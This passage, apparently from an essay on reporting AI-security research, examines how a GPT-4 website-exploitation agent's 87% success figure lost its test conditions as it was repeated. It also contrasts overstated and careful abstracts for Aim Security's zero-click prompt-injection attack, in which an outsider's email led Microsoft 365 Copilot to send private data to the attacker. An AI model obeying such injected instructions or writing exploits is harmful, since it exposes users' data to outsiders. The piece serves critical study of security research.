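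The team withheld its prompt from the public version and offered it on request. OpenAI had asked for this after seeing the findings, and the team argued that withholding such details was normal practice in security and advanced AI research. These reasons are reasonable, since a prompt that makes an agent better at breaking into websites could help unskilled attackers, who are the least able to write their own.

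The prompt that Fang, Bindu and colleagues withheld was probably one of the most important parts of their result. Another group had reported considerably weaker results at about the same time. Fang, Bindu and colleagues guessed that the difference was largely due to the prompt, but noted that it was hard to tell because the other group hadn't released the details of its agent. Readers of their own paper have the same difficulty without the prompt. They also stressed that their agent took only 91 lines of code, which suggests that a skilled attacker could build something similar without seeing the prompt, so withholding it did more to prevent checking than to stop capable criminals.

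As a compromise, the team could have published a fingerprint of the prompt, given the prompt and transcripts to two named reviewers, and promised to release everything within a year. Once better models are in wide use, an old GPT-4 prompt is little help to an attacker, but others can still use it to check the result.

Later tests, including Mythos Preview's on Linux, support the general claim that AI agents can exploit known flaws. The Linux targets were harder than most of the websites in the 2024 set. Harder targets also explain why Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than GPT-4, had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits on its own. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) again described Mythos Preview as a step change over earlier models. But these are the developer's own tests, and none used the original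 15 flaws with the original prompt, so they don't show whether the 87% figure was right.

The 87% figure has since been repeated without the conditions of the test. The 2024 abstract gives the number of flaws and the effect of removing the descriptions, but not the five attempts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the figure without the number of flaws or attempts, and calls the two open-source scanners "commercial". A reader of the survey could easily assume that GPT-4 beat the security industry's best products in a large test.

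### Two abstracts for the email attack

People who cite a paper often copy from its abstract, so the conditions of a claim belong there. The email attack on Copilot could easily have had an abstract like this:

> **Overstated version.** We present the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. With a single email, hackers can silently steal an organisation's most sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, bypassing all its defences. The attack exploits a fundamental flaw in language models and affects every assistant that reads email. Every organisation using Copilot was exposed for months.

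Each sentence starts from something true. Aim Security did demonstrate the theft of data without a click, and the flaw did stay open for months. But "can" hides an unknown success rate, "all of its defences" claims knowledge of Microsoft's internal controls, and "every assistant" presents an argument from design as a test result. An abstract that keeps to the evidence is only slightly longer:

In January 2025, Aim Security demonstrated an indirect prompt injection on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was already in use. An outsider's email caused Copilot to send the outsider private data without the user clicking on anything. The attack required Copilot to have access to the user's mail, the email to pass the spam filter, and the user to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. No success rate is available. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and said it had fully fixed it by June 2025,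 but outsiders cannot rerun the attack on the old version. Neither company knows of any customer who lost data, though a theft might have left little trace. Other assistants that read outside text alongside their instructions may have the same weakness, but the demonstration did not cover them.
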